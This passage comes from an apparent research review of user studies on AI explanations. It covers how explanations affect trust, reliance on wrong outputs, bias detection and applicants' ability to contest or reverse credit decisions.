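In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI system's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and the explanation always supported the answer. People rated their trust on a seven-point scale and said what it was based on. They named the explanation in about 65% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, which is not a significant difference.

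Fan and colleagues summarise this by saying that users trust both kinds of answer almost equally. The rest of their results are more varied.

| Answers rated | Trust when the AI was right | Trust when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People relied on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| People relied on their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
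| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

People trusted wrong answers much less when the question was easy or when they used their own knowledge. The ratings in the first row may be nearly equal partly because people who recognise a wrong answer will probably say they relied on what they knew, which puts their low ratings in the second row. But the results for medical and business questions are concerning, because people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. Many people consult AI systems on these subjects because they can't check the answers themselves.

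Everyone in this study saw explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the trust. People might have trusted the answers just as much without them. Although each person gave 40 ratings, Fan and colleagues treated most ratings as independent, which can make differences between subjects look more certain than they are. The system was also wrong three times out of four, which is not typical.

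Still, these results suggest that readers can't tell from an explanation's style that an answer is wrong. The wrong answers that people trusted most came with explanations that sounded like an expert's.

### A study in which bogus explanations did not persuade

Researchers at the University of Bremen got a different result in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023). They asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, using the lyrics and a 20-second clip. An AI system then gave its predictions, which were right half the time. Forty people also read "bogus explanations", which sounded plausible but had no connection to how the system had made its predictions.

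Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations ever switched to the system's answer, compared with ten of the 40 who didn't. A difference of three people could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that the bogus reasons put people off. The groups also weren't quite comparable. The people who later saw explanations had already done better on their own, with 70% correct against 63%, and three of them knew several of the songs.

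People who were given explanations reported somewhat more trust in the system, although they followed it no more often. On a scale from −2 to 2, their median trust score was −0.22, against −0.55 for the others. Only 31 people completed this questionnaire, so the gap is also weak evidence. But it is a useful example of how trust and reliance can differ, because a researcher would have concluded that the explanations worked if they had only the questionnaire, and that the explanations did nothing if they had only the choices.

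Some readers were sceptical of the explanations, and one noticed that they contradicted one another from song to song. But nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned things like the singer's delivery, even though the system was given only the lyrics, artist and country.

The task probably explains much of the difference from the study by Sadeghi and colleagues. In both experiments, people answered before they saw the system's prediction, and the system was no better than chance. But most people have an opinion about a song, while few have one about the chemistry of drinking water, and Sadeghi and colleagues deliberately chose cases that people would find hard to judge. The results of Fan and colleagues also fit this pattern, since people's own knowledge made them trust wrong answers less. If this is right, misleading explanations are most dangerous for people who have nothing to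 check them against, such as a refused applicant who doesn't know how the bank's model works.

### Feature attributions and human judgement

A loan officer has more evidence, because she can compare the explanation with the applicant's file. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a comparison helps people catch errors. 218 people rated how well six job applicants suited a post in insurance and finance. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature, such as grades or English skills, had counted for or against the applicant.

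The charts for the wrong scores contained visible clues to the errors. One showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against her, although her CV showed that the grade was above average. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to notice such conflicts and move away from the score. The charts made little difference for accurate scores.

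This result is a bigger problem for a standard than the results on bogus explanations, because a rule requiring faithfulness would not have excluded these charts. They were consistent with the scores they explained and showed where the system had gone wrong. They also made people feel better informed. Those who saw the charts rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.58 for those who didn't.

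Participants noticed the errors to some extent. They trusted the accurate scores 0.44 points more than the wrong ones, mainly because the wrong ones didn't match what they expected. Recruitment experience, which 40% of participants had, did not change the main results. But the analysis that found the charts' harmful effect was exploratory, and the "true" suitability of each applicant was an average of six graduate students' opinions. All the wrong scores were too low, so the study doesn't show whether charts would make people equally likely to accept scores that were too high.

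Feature attributions can also change which facts people pay attention to. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, had 607 people play a lending game for real money. Each player saw ten characteristics of a borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and gender, and decided whether to invest. Players who invested doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it otherwise. The borrowers were real people whose repayment choices the researchers had collected earlier.

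Players first made ten decisions alone. They then made 20 with an AI system that predicted whether each borrower would repay and was right about 70% of the time. For about half the players, coloured bars produced with LIME showed how each of the borrower's characteristics had affected the prediction. Finally, all players decided again about the first ten borrowers without help.

With the bars, players were 5.2 percentage points less likely to follow a prediction that a borrower would repay, but they began to weigh the borrowers' characteristics as the model did. The bars showed competitiveness, patience and gender as the most important, and all three came to matter more in the players' decisions. The increase for gender was 4.9 percentage points per standard deviation. Agreeableness, which the bars showed as unimportant, came to matter less.

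If the model has found a real pattern, people learn something from its explanations. But the model counted being male against a borrower, and players who saw this became less willing to invest in men. A loan officer could learn to discriminate in the same way from her bank's system. Bauer and colleagues also found that people changed their beliefs unevenly, and attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already thinks. They warn that explanations could reinforce stereotypes, and suggest pairing transparency rules with measures to keep sensitive personal information out of such systems.

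This is a working paper about a game played by strangers, and real loan officers have training and rules that may limit the effect. Still, participants followed some of the system's predictions less while adopting more of its reasoning, which a study that measures only whether people follow the system can miss.

### Convincing narratives and overestimated accuracy

*Tell Me a Story!* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn SHAP values and counterfactuals into prose. In a survey of the general public, over 90% of respondents found the SHAP narratives convincing. This is good evidence that people accept prose more easily than a chart. But the rating measures how plausible a narrative seems, and a fluent one that misreported the SHAP values might have scored just as well.

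*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with how reliable the answers were. When people read the model's ordinary explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve the answers.

In the same study, Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. People's confidence then matched the model's more closely, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So explanations can make trust more accurate as well as inflate it, at least when the model's internal confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

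### Why trust and satisfaction scores are poor evidence

Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies in a meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between how explainable AI systems are and how much people trust them.

A pooled correlation has the same limits as the studies it combines, even if a provider cites it as proof that explanations work. If a study measures only how much people trusted a system, and not whether the system deserved that trust, it counts a rise in trust the same whether the explanation was empty or good. Adding more such studies makes the correlation more precise but doesn't show whether the trust was deserved.

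Satisfaction scores have a similar problem. They are evidence of an explanation's quality only to the extent that good and bad explanations receive different scores, and in the chess and pension experiments the scores were similar. Suppose a regulator thinks a bank's letters are equally likely to be informative or empty, and that informative letters would get a good satisfaction score 80% of the time and empty ones 78%. If the bank's letters get a good score, the probability that they are informative rises from 50% to only 50.6%.

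Satisfaction scores may reflect something other than the explanation. In the pension experiment, people who were more satisfied with their practice made smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.39). Shymanski and colleagues think this is because people were happier when they did well, whatever explanations they had received. Satisfaction with the agent had almost no relation to their errors (−0.07).

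Trust has another drawback as a measure of explanations, because an informative explanation should sometimes lower it. If a bank's letter reveals that an applicant's postcode counted against her, she may justifiably trust the bank less. A standard that rewarded high trust would penalise that letter and favour one that left the postcode out. Rewarding low trust would be no better, since people can be too suspicious of a system that is usually right.

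Questionnaires are still useful for some purposes. If applicants say they can't follow a letter, the bank should rewrite it. Trust ratings can also be informative when researchers know which outputs were right and compare the ratings for right and wrong ones, as Fan and colleagues did. Similarly, researchers can check explanations by asking people questions they could answer only if they had learned something true about the decision, such as whether a different postcode would have changed it.

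## Experiments on reliance and the quality of decisions

A loan officer may trust her bank's scoring system and like its explanations, yet still approve loans that the system scored wrongly. To find out whether the explanations help her, researchers have to compare her decisions when the system is right and when it is wrong.

### Measuring whether people catch errors

A user's discrimination is the percentage of correct outputs she accepts minus the percentage of wrong outputs she accepts. The term here refers to telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not to unfair treatment of applicants. Someone who accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one scores 100 points. Someone who accepts everything scores 0, as does, on average, someone who decides by tossing a coin.

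Suppose the officer accepts 80% of the system's correct outputs and 60% of its wrong ones, so her discrimination is 20 points. After the bank adds explanations, she accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 80% of the wrong ones. She relies on the system more, but her discrimination has halved to 10 points. She could have got the same figures without explanations by tossing a coin for each application, accepting the output unread on heads and judging as before on tails.

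Explanations make her decisions more accurate only if the system is right more than two-thirds of the time. If *a* is the share of cases the system gets right and each decision is a yes or no, her accuracy is 0.8*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*) without explanations and 0.9*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*) with them.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 80% | 90% | 100% |
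| Wrong outputs accepted | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| Her accuracy if the system is right 90% of the time | 76% | 83% | 90% |
| Her accuracy if it is right 70% of the time | 68% | 69% | 70% |
| Her accuracy if it is right 50% of the time | 60% | 55% | 50% |

When the system is very accurate, the explanations appear to improve the officer's decisions, although the bank would do even better using the system alone. When the system is 70% accurate, as in many experiments, her accuracy barely changes even though she has become half as good at spotting errors.

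Discrimination also has a weakness, because it partly reflects how well people decide without the system. An officer who never looks at the system's output but is right 70% of the time will agree with 70% of its correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives her a score of 40 points. The measure therefore works best for comparing similar groups of people with and without explanations.

Another solution is to have people answer before they see the output and count only the cases where they disagree with it. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed used two measures of this kind. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the system's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives discrimination for cases of disagreement.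 Another 10 studies used simple rates of over- and under-reliance, and the last two assessed whether the system's overall influence on people was good or bad. Sixteen of the 22 also reported plain accuracy.

### More reliance on right and wrong predictions

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested prose explanations on 320 people. Half judged from census records whether someone earned more than a certain amount, and half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. The language model GPT-4o made a prediction for each case and was right about 72–76% of the time on income and 67–69% on students. Within each half, one group saw only the prediction, and the other three also read the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone judged 20 cases and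 learned after each one whether they had been right.

Marusich and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between their four groups (*p* = 0.44), although they had predicted that more persuasive texts would make people follow the model more and decide less accurately. People followed the model more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.03). The increase for persuasive texts was just short of significant, and the increase for extremely persuasive texts was smaller, perhaps because readers found them overdone.

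People followed the model more often without getting more cases right, even though the model was fairly accurate. To find out why, Marusich and colleagues separated the model's right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right. Among those who read explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. The same thing happens in the invented example. The accuracy of the model in the study was close to the level at which such a change barely affects how many cases people get right.

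This analysis was exploratory, and so were the results that provide the strongest evidence against the persuasive texts. People took longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, and their response times varied more. About 23% of people in the two persuasive groups were more accurate than the model, compared with 31% of those who got a neutral explanation or none. That difference was not significant, so it only weakly suggests that persuasion makes people worse at catching errors.

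Two other recent studies fit this picture. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they increased people's tendency to follow the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, and the paper warns against reading the gain as better discrimination. (It didn't find that people overrode wrong advice measurably less often, either.)

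*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants the AI's advice in stages. They got 37.0% of the questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose over the three stages. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit or harm from the explanation.

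### Explanations people can talk to

A conversation might help an officer more than a static paragraph, because she can ask questions. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications each. Participants first decided alone, then could change their decision after seeing the prediction of a system that was right 70% of the time.

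One group saw only the prediction. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals. A third got the same explanations from a chatbot with fixed menus. A fourth used a version of that chatbot that directed participants back to the factors they had used in their own first decision. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4, which fetched the explanations and put them into words.

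He and colleagues report how often each group was right and how often it agreed with the system. Since every decision was a yes or no, readers can estimate from these averages how many of the system's right and wrong outputs each group accepted.

| Group | Accuracy | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
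| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 1 point |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 90% | 87% | 3 points |
| Chatbot that revisits their reasons | 64% | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| Language-model assistant | 63% | 87% | 93% | −6 points |

Rounding in the published averages could shift the discrimination figures by about two points, so the ranking of the middle three groups is unreliable. All five groups were bad at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and each would have been more accurate by accepting every output.

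The harm is clearer in the measure of self-reliance, which is how often people who had the right answer kept it when the system was wrong. They kept it 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the language-model assistant. Every kind of explanation reduced self-reliance significantly, and the assistant reduced it significantly more than the dashboard did. Each person saw only three wrong outputs, so individual scores are crude, but the group averages are far apart.

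People whose first answer was wrong switched to a correct output 35% of the time without explanations and 60% of the time with explanations from the menu chatbot. This was the only significant gain of this kind, and it roughly cancelled out the extra errors. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

He et al. suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. The group with the language-model assistant was also the worst at naming the factors that mattered most to the system, although it spent about an hour on the study, compared with 22 minutes for people who saw only predictions. This group was added later, outside the preregistered plan, so its results need to be replicated. But they are a warning to any bank that plans to give its officers a chatbot that explains credit scores.

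### Trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated why explanations might make people follow wrong advice. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI system's answer. The model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw SHAP values for each answer.

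In their account, explanations make a system seem transparent, which helps people reject wrong advice. But this apparent transparency also makes people think the system is more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both lead them to give up correct answers for wrong ones. In their statistical model, the two harmful paths together (0.43) are larger than the helpful one (−0.26).

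The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so the experiment directly supports only the first step, that people who see explanations rate the system as more transparent. The evidence for the other steps is correlations between people's behaviour and a questionnaire they filled in afterwards, and having just followed a system's advice many times may itself lead people to say they trust it. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with switching to wrong answers (0.105) or to right ones (0.039). With 200 people, correlations this small could easily be chance. The abstract's statement that these mechanisms "foster overreliance" is therefore stronger than the evidence.

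Matschak and colleagues also stress that the two harmful paths had no equivalent when the advice was correct. But in total, perceived transparency was associated about as strongly with switching to right answers (0.174) as with switching to wrong ones (0.173). As in the other experiments, it was associated with more reliance in general.

The idea about responsibility is still worth testing properly. An officer who feels that the system made the decision has less reason to check it, and an explanation that reads like a colleague's reasoning could encourage that feeling. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs, but didn't test this.

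### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Perhaps a small change to the advice could prevent the harm. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such changes in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were equally common. The control group got an answer with an explanation. A second group also got a standing reminder to verify the information, and a third saw the words with the highest model uncertainty highlighted in red. A fourth got the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

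On the law questions, people were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with advice. Someone who always knew whether to follow the advice would have reached 62.1%. None of the additions changed accuracy significantly. The reminder improved the balance of reliance, because people followed bad advice less often without rejecting more of the good advice. Highlighting and hidden answers made people keep their own answers more often when the advice was bad, but also seemed to make them less likely to follow good advice. On the bean jars, no addition improved the balance.

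The reminder's success is a little strange, since it was the same for every answer and gave no clue about which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the question. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning they see every time. There were only two law questions, so the result may also be specific to them.

Bo and colleagues measure the balance with a ratio, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice. In the invented example, it falls from 1.33 to 1.13. However, the ratio can be high for people who hardly use the system. Someone who follows 4% of good advice and 1% of bad advice has a ratio of 4, but she ignores nearly all the good advice, and her discrimination is only 3 points.

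### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The best-known evidence in favour of explanations comes from a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the task. People solved mazes with the help of an AI system. Solving a hard maze takes a long time, but checking is worth the effort if an explanation lets someone see quickly that the proposed route runs into a wall. On this account, people over-rely because checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth, and a good explanation reduces that effort.

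This account is convincing for mazes, but a loan officer has no equivalent of a wall to check for. If the system shows that a short time in the job lowered an applicant's score by 30 points, she can check the employment date, but not whether the applicant will repay. Cau and Spano (2025) note in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* that both the AI and the explanations in the maze study were simulated, so the study also doesn't show how often real explanation methods make checking easier.

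The same account implies that people should check more carefully when more depends on the answer. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested this on 52 people who used an AI system to diagnose a made-up bone disease in cartoon creatures. The system was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group could earn a larger bonus, needed higher accuracy to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. This group took longer over its decisions but accepted more of the system's wrong diagnoses.

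That result is weak evidence against the idea that effort alone prevents over-reliance. The groups were small, and both rated the diagnoses as equally important, so participants may not have felt the difference in stakes. Johnson also didn't test explanations. Perhaps people under pressure defer to the system when they can't verify its answer, in which case higher stakes would help only where people can check.

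Cau and Spano's own experiment gives a more hopeful result for credit decisions. After eight practice cases with feedback, 288 people each judged eight loan applications. Some worked without an AI system, some saw the system's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Neither feature attributions nor counterfactuals improved people's accuracy significantly by the study's strict threshold. But counterfactuals did improve it in a follow-up analysis that separated the AI's right and wrong predictions.

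Judging by the coefficients, this gain seems to have come almost entirely from cases where the AI was wrong (0.87 in log-odds, which more than doubles the odds of a right answer). Where the AI was right, there was almost no gain (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). If so, people with counterfactuals rejected more wrong predictions without rejecting more right ones, which is what an explanation should achieve. This reading assumes that wrong predictions were the baseline in the analysis. Cau and Spano describe the pattern more cautiously, as a trade-off in which counterfactuals sometimes confuse people when the AI is right. Because the analysis was unplanned, the result is a good reason to run another experiment, but not yet to adopt a rule favoring counterfactuals.

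### Making people think first

Another remedy changes when people see the advice. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept a system's output, for example by having them decide first. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in a nutrition task. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but people liked them less. Choosing a design by user satisfaction would therefore have led to more over-reliance.

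Raees and Papangelis still count cognitive forcing among the few methods that have improved appropriate reliance, and list explanations based on features or similar examples as having no effect. But having participants decide before they see the advice has since become routine in experiments, including 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed and those of He, Matschak and Bo and their colleagues. Participants still followed a lot of wrong advice, so deciding first clearly doesn't solve the problem. These experiments can't show whether it helped somewhat, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice immediately.

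Stronger versions have had mixed results too. The chatbot that revisited people's own reasons, which He and colleagues designed partly as a form of cognitive forcing, was no better than the simpler chatbot. The hidden answers in Bo and colleagues' experiment made people more independent, but people took much longer to process them.

Some researchers expected forcing to help mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking. Cau and Spano measured this trait and found that it made no significant difference to accuracy when people saw explanations, but they didn't use a forcing design.

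### What the pooled studies show about accuracy

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions. People who received AI predictions with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who decided alone. Most of this gain probably comes from the predictions, so the figure doesn't prove that explanations work, though a company could easily quote it that way.

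The fairer comparison is with people who received only the AI's predictions. Among 7,706 participants, explanations improved decisions by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In He and colleagues' experiment, where the standard deviation of accuracy was about 11 percentage points, an effect of this size would mean about one more correct decision in a hundred.

Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively.

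| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations (standard deviations) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | No |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| High | 0.28 | Yes |

Explanations seemed to help more in weaker studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer clearly different from zero. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example, so the pooled evidence doesn't support the advantage Cau and Spano saw for counterfactuals.

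Haag identified only one earlier meta-analysis, a 2022 analysis of nine articles that found no benefit from explanations over predictions alone. Haag's own meta-analysis covered three times as many articles and found only a small benefit, which depends partly on the weaker studies.

An average near zero could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help in some cases and harm in others. The results varied moderately between studies, but most of this variation disappeared when Haag removed five unusual results. This suggests that explanations rarely affect accuracy. It is little evidence about whether they help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, because an explanation that makes people accept more of both can leave accuracy unchanged. The small average gain could come entirely from people deferring more often to systems that are usually right.

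### What separates helpful explanations from harmful ones

An explanation helps readers tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it differs between the two and readers notice and act on the difference. Maze explanations can meet both conditions. The persuasive texts in Marusich and colleagues' experiment probably failed the first, since a language model can write a fluent argument for either answer. The bar charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring experiment met only the first. They contained visible clues to the errors, but people still stayed closer to the wrong scores. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, the difference was hard to miss, and readers got better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

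People also need something to check an explanation against. In the experiments on trust, people's own knowledge partly protected them from wrong answers. A loan officer has the applicant's file, so an explanation that lists the data the system used could help her spot a mistyped income. It would help her much less if the data were correct but the model weighted them wrongly, because nothing in the file would reveal that. If this is right, explanations will expose errors in the data better than errors in the model. None of these experiments compared the two, although the difference matters a great deal for what standard-setters can expect from human oversight.

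How much an uncritical reader loses depends on the system's accuracy. If the system is right 95% of the time and its errors are harmless, explanations that only increase reliance may do more good than harm. If its errors fall mainly on one group of applicants, the same explanations could raise overall accuracy while making that group worse off, which a test of overall accuracy would not detect.

### The limits of paid online tasks

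Nearly all this evidence comes from people paid a few pounds or dollars to make on-screen judgments about strangers. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 had novice participants and seven used a simulated AI system. Professionals may do better because they know the work, or worse because they are busy and used to the system.

Paid participants may also skip the explanations. In a task about predicting which university students would drop out, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people they tested missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. Their accuracy still rose from 65.5% alone to 72.3% with the system, which was right 73% of the time, so they weren't just clicking at random. Those who decided fastest were no less accurate than the rest.

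The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the system agreed with everyone's first answer and participants had little reason to read on. Spillner and colleagues concluded that the instruction was a poor measure of whether people took the task seriously. But busy loan officers may well skip explanations for the same reason, so part of this apparent flaw in online studies could reflect how people behave at work.

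Short experiments also give participants little time to learn, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for research on human–AI interaction to address human learning explicitly. An officer who uses the same system for a year could learn where it tends to fail, and explanations might help her do so. Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every case and still saw no gain in accuracy, but 20 cases provide much less experience than a year of use.

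Researchers often make their systems wrong 30% or even 50% of the time to get enough errors to study. A deployed system may be wrong far less often, and people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them. An officer on the job could therefore be worse at telling the system's errors from its correct answers than these experiments suggest, even if she is more skilled than the participants were.

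A bank could measure this among its own officers, but only with cases where it knows the right answer. It learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the people it refused would have.

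## Studies of people who are the subject of a decision

Most research on explanations leaves out the people a decision is about, such as applicants a bank refuses. All 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and all 33 that Haag pooled, tested people who make decisions with the help of an AI system. Yet legal rights to an explanation belong mainly to the people those decisions are about.

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys that suggest researchers rarely test explanation methods on people. One found that researchers had tested only 21% of counterfactual methods on people, and the other put the figure at 20% for explanation methods in general. When researchers do recruit people, they usually use crowdsourcing platforms.

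Explanations could work better or worse for a refused applicant than for a paid volunteer. The applicant sees only one decision and has no other cases to compare it with. But she knows her circumstances better than the bank does, and she has a strong reason to read the letter carefully.

### Recognising discrimination

According to Barocas and colleagues, advocates of explanations hope that they will help people recognise when they should contest a decision. *Discrimination Exposed?* (Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun, 2025) tested whether explanations help people detect discrimination by an algorithm. According to Ustun's (2025) summary on social media, explanations don't help, even when people have had training and the researchers control what they believe.

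Training the participants makes it less likely that they failed because they couldn't read the explanations. Controlling their beliefs makes it less likely that they failed because they held different views about the facts, such as whether postcode and race are correlated. An applicant reading a letter from her bank has neither advantage, so she would probably do no better.

Goyal, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped people detect bias when a model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a proxy, an input that stands in for the characteristic. The explanations also made people agree more with the biased model. This is a problem for credit decisions because the law generally forbids lenders to use race or sex, so any remaining discrimination is likely to work through proxies such as postcode.

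Readers may not be entirely to blame, because discrimination usually shows up only in a comparison, as in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. An applicant who has only one letter can't make that comparison.

Fuller explanations may make people more likely to rely on a flawed model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), about 80 people each judged eight cases with the help of a discriminatory model. Those who got the fullest explanations agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Their rate of over-reliance was also higher (89.3% against 75.3%). In the group that got the least explanation, 12 of 28 people noticed problems with race or gender in the predictions, more than in either of the other groups. Only three people in the study showed even a partial understanding of which information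 most affected the model's predictions.

*Do explanations expose bias?* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with images. People chose between a fair and a biased face-recognition model after seeing which pixels each had relied on. When one model was biased on dark-skinned faces, they picked the fair model 52.8% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. When the bias concerned light-skinned faces, they picked the biased model 58.1% of the time. Their confidence was not related to which model was fair. This is only supporting evidence, because highlighted pixels are very different from a refusal letter.

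Even a reader who spots a suspicious factor may not know what to do about it. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh) discusses an algorithm designed for Austria's public employment service to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm lowered the predicted chance for women, people with care responsibilities and non-European citizens. The service did not support people whose predicted chance was below 25%, or those at 66% or above.

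If women really do have worse chances in the labour market, a woman looking for work will not find a mistake in the prediction by reading a faithful explanation of it. Fahimi and colleagues think this situation calls for political action or redistribution, but that people could bring a legal claim if the data misrepresent them because of structural inequality. That distinction seems too simple, since a court could still find it unlawful to count a woman's sex against her when the statistics are right. But it shows why telling her which factors mattered may not be enough for her to contest the decision.

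### What legal experts thought of the explanations

State and colleagues asked academics and professionals who work on law and AI whether explanations would support a challenge to a decision. They collected nine questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

The experts considered an imaginary European bank that automatically refuses credit when a model's risk score reaches 0.5. The model was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) trained on credit records from southern Germany. In the questionnaire, the experts acted as the bank's internal legal consultant and judged explanations meant for an ordinary customer. The explanations came from SHAP, the counterfactual method DiCE, and LORE, which gave one rule that led to the decision and another that would have reversed it.

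The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They had mixed views on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and State and colleagues could not say that any one method complied. The experts' judgements depended most on whether an explanation would let the customer exercise her rights.

Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, which State and colleagues cite, recommends telling people which categories of data the organisation used, why it considers those categories relevant, how it built any profile of them and how it used that profile in the decision. A SHAP chart can show an applicant that time in the job lowered her score, but not why the bank considers it relevant, which she would need to know to argue that it shouldn't count.

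Nine experts can reveal problems with an explanation, but not how common those problems are. The experts also considered a favourable case, because State and colleagues assumed that the bank gave its explanations voluntarily and truthfully. The study was done before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, when the AI Act was still a draft. None of the participants contested a decision, so the study shows only what lawyers expect customers to need.

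### Reasons that would not change the result

An applicant may care less about arguing with the bank than about getting a loan next time. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, checked whether the reasons in refusal letters would help her do so. They calculated a "responsiveness score" for each input, the share of possible changes to that input that would lead to approval:

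*μⱼ*(*x*) = Pr[ *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval | *a* ∈ *Aⱼ*(*x*) ]

Here *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the model. *Aⱼ*(*x*) is the set of changes she could make to input *j*, together with any automatic consequences, such as getting older as her account history lengthens. In one of their examples, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so having one scores 1. Her age scores 0 because she can't change it.

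Cheon and colleagues then trained models on three public credit datasets and produced up to four reasons for each refusal, following the American advice on how many to list. The table gives their results for logistic regression, a fairly simple kind of model, as shares of all refused applicants.

| Dataset | One change could bring approval | SHAP's list names such a change | LIME's list names such a change |
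|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

On the home equity data, SHAP therefore helped only about 55% of the people whom a list of single changes could have helped, and on the German data it helped none. Removing inputs that nobody can change, such as age, improved SHAP's lists, but on the home equity data 70.3% of them still contained no single change that would work, down from 77.3%.

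That last figure overstates the methods' failure. Another 36.8% of refused applicants in that dataset could get approval only by changing two or more inputs together. A letter naming all of those inputs could be quite useful, but the study would count each one as unresponsive. The remaining 22.2% could not get approval by any change, so no list could have helped them reapply.

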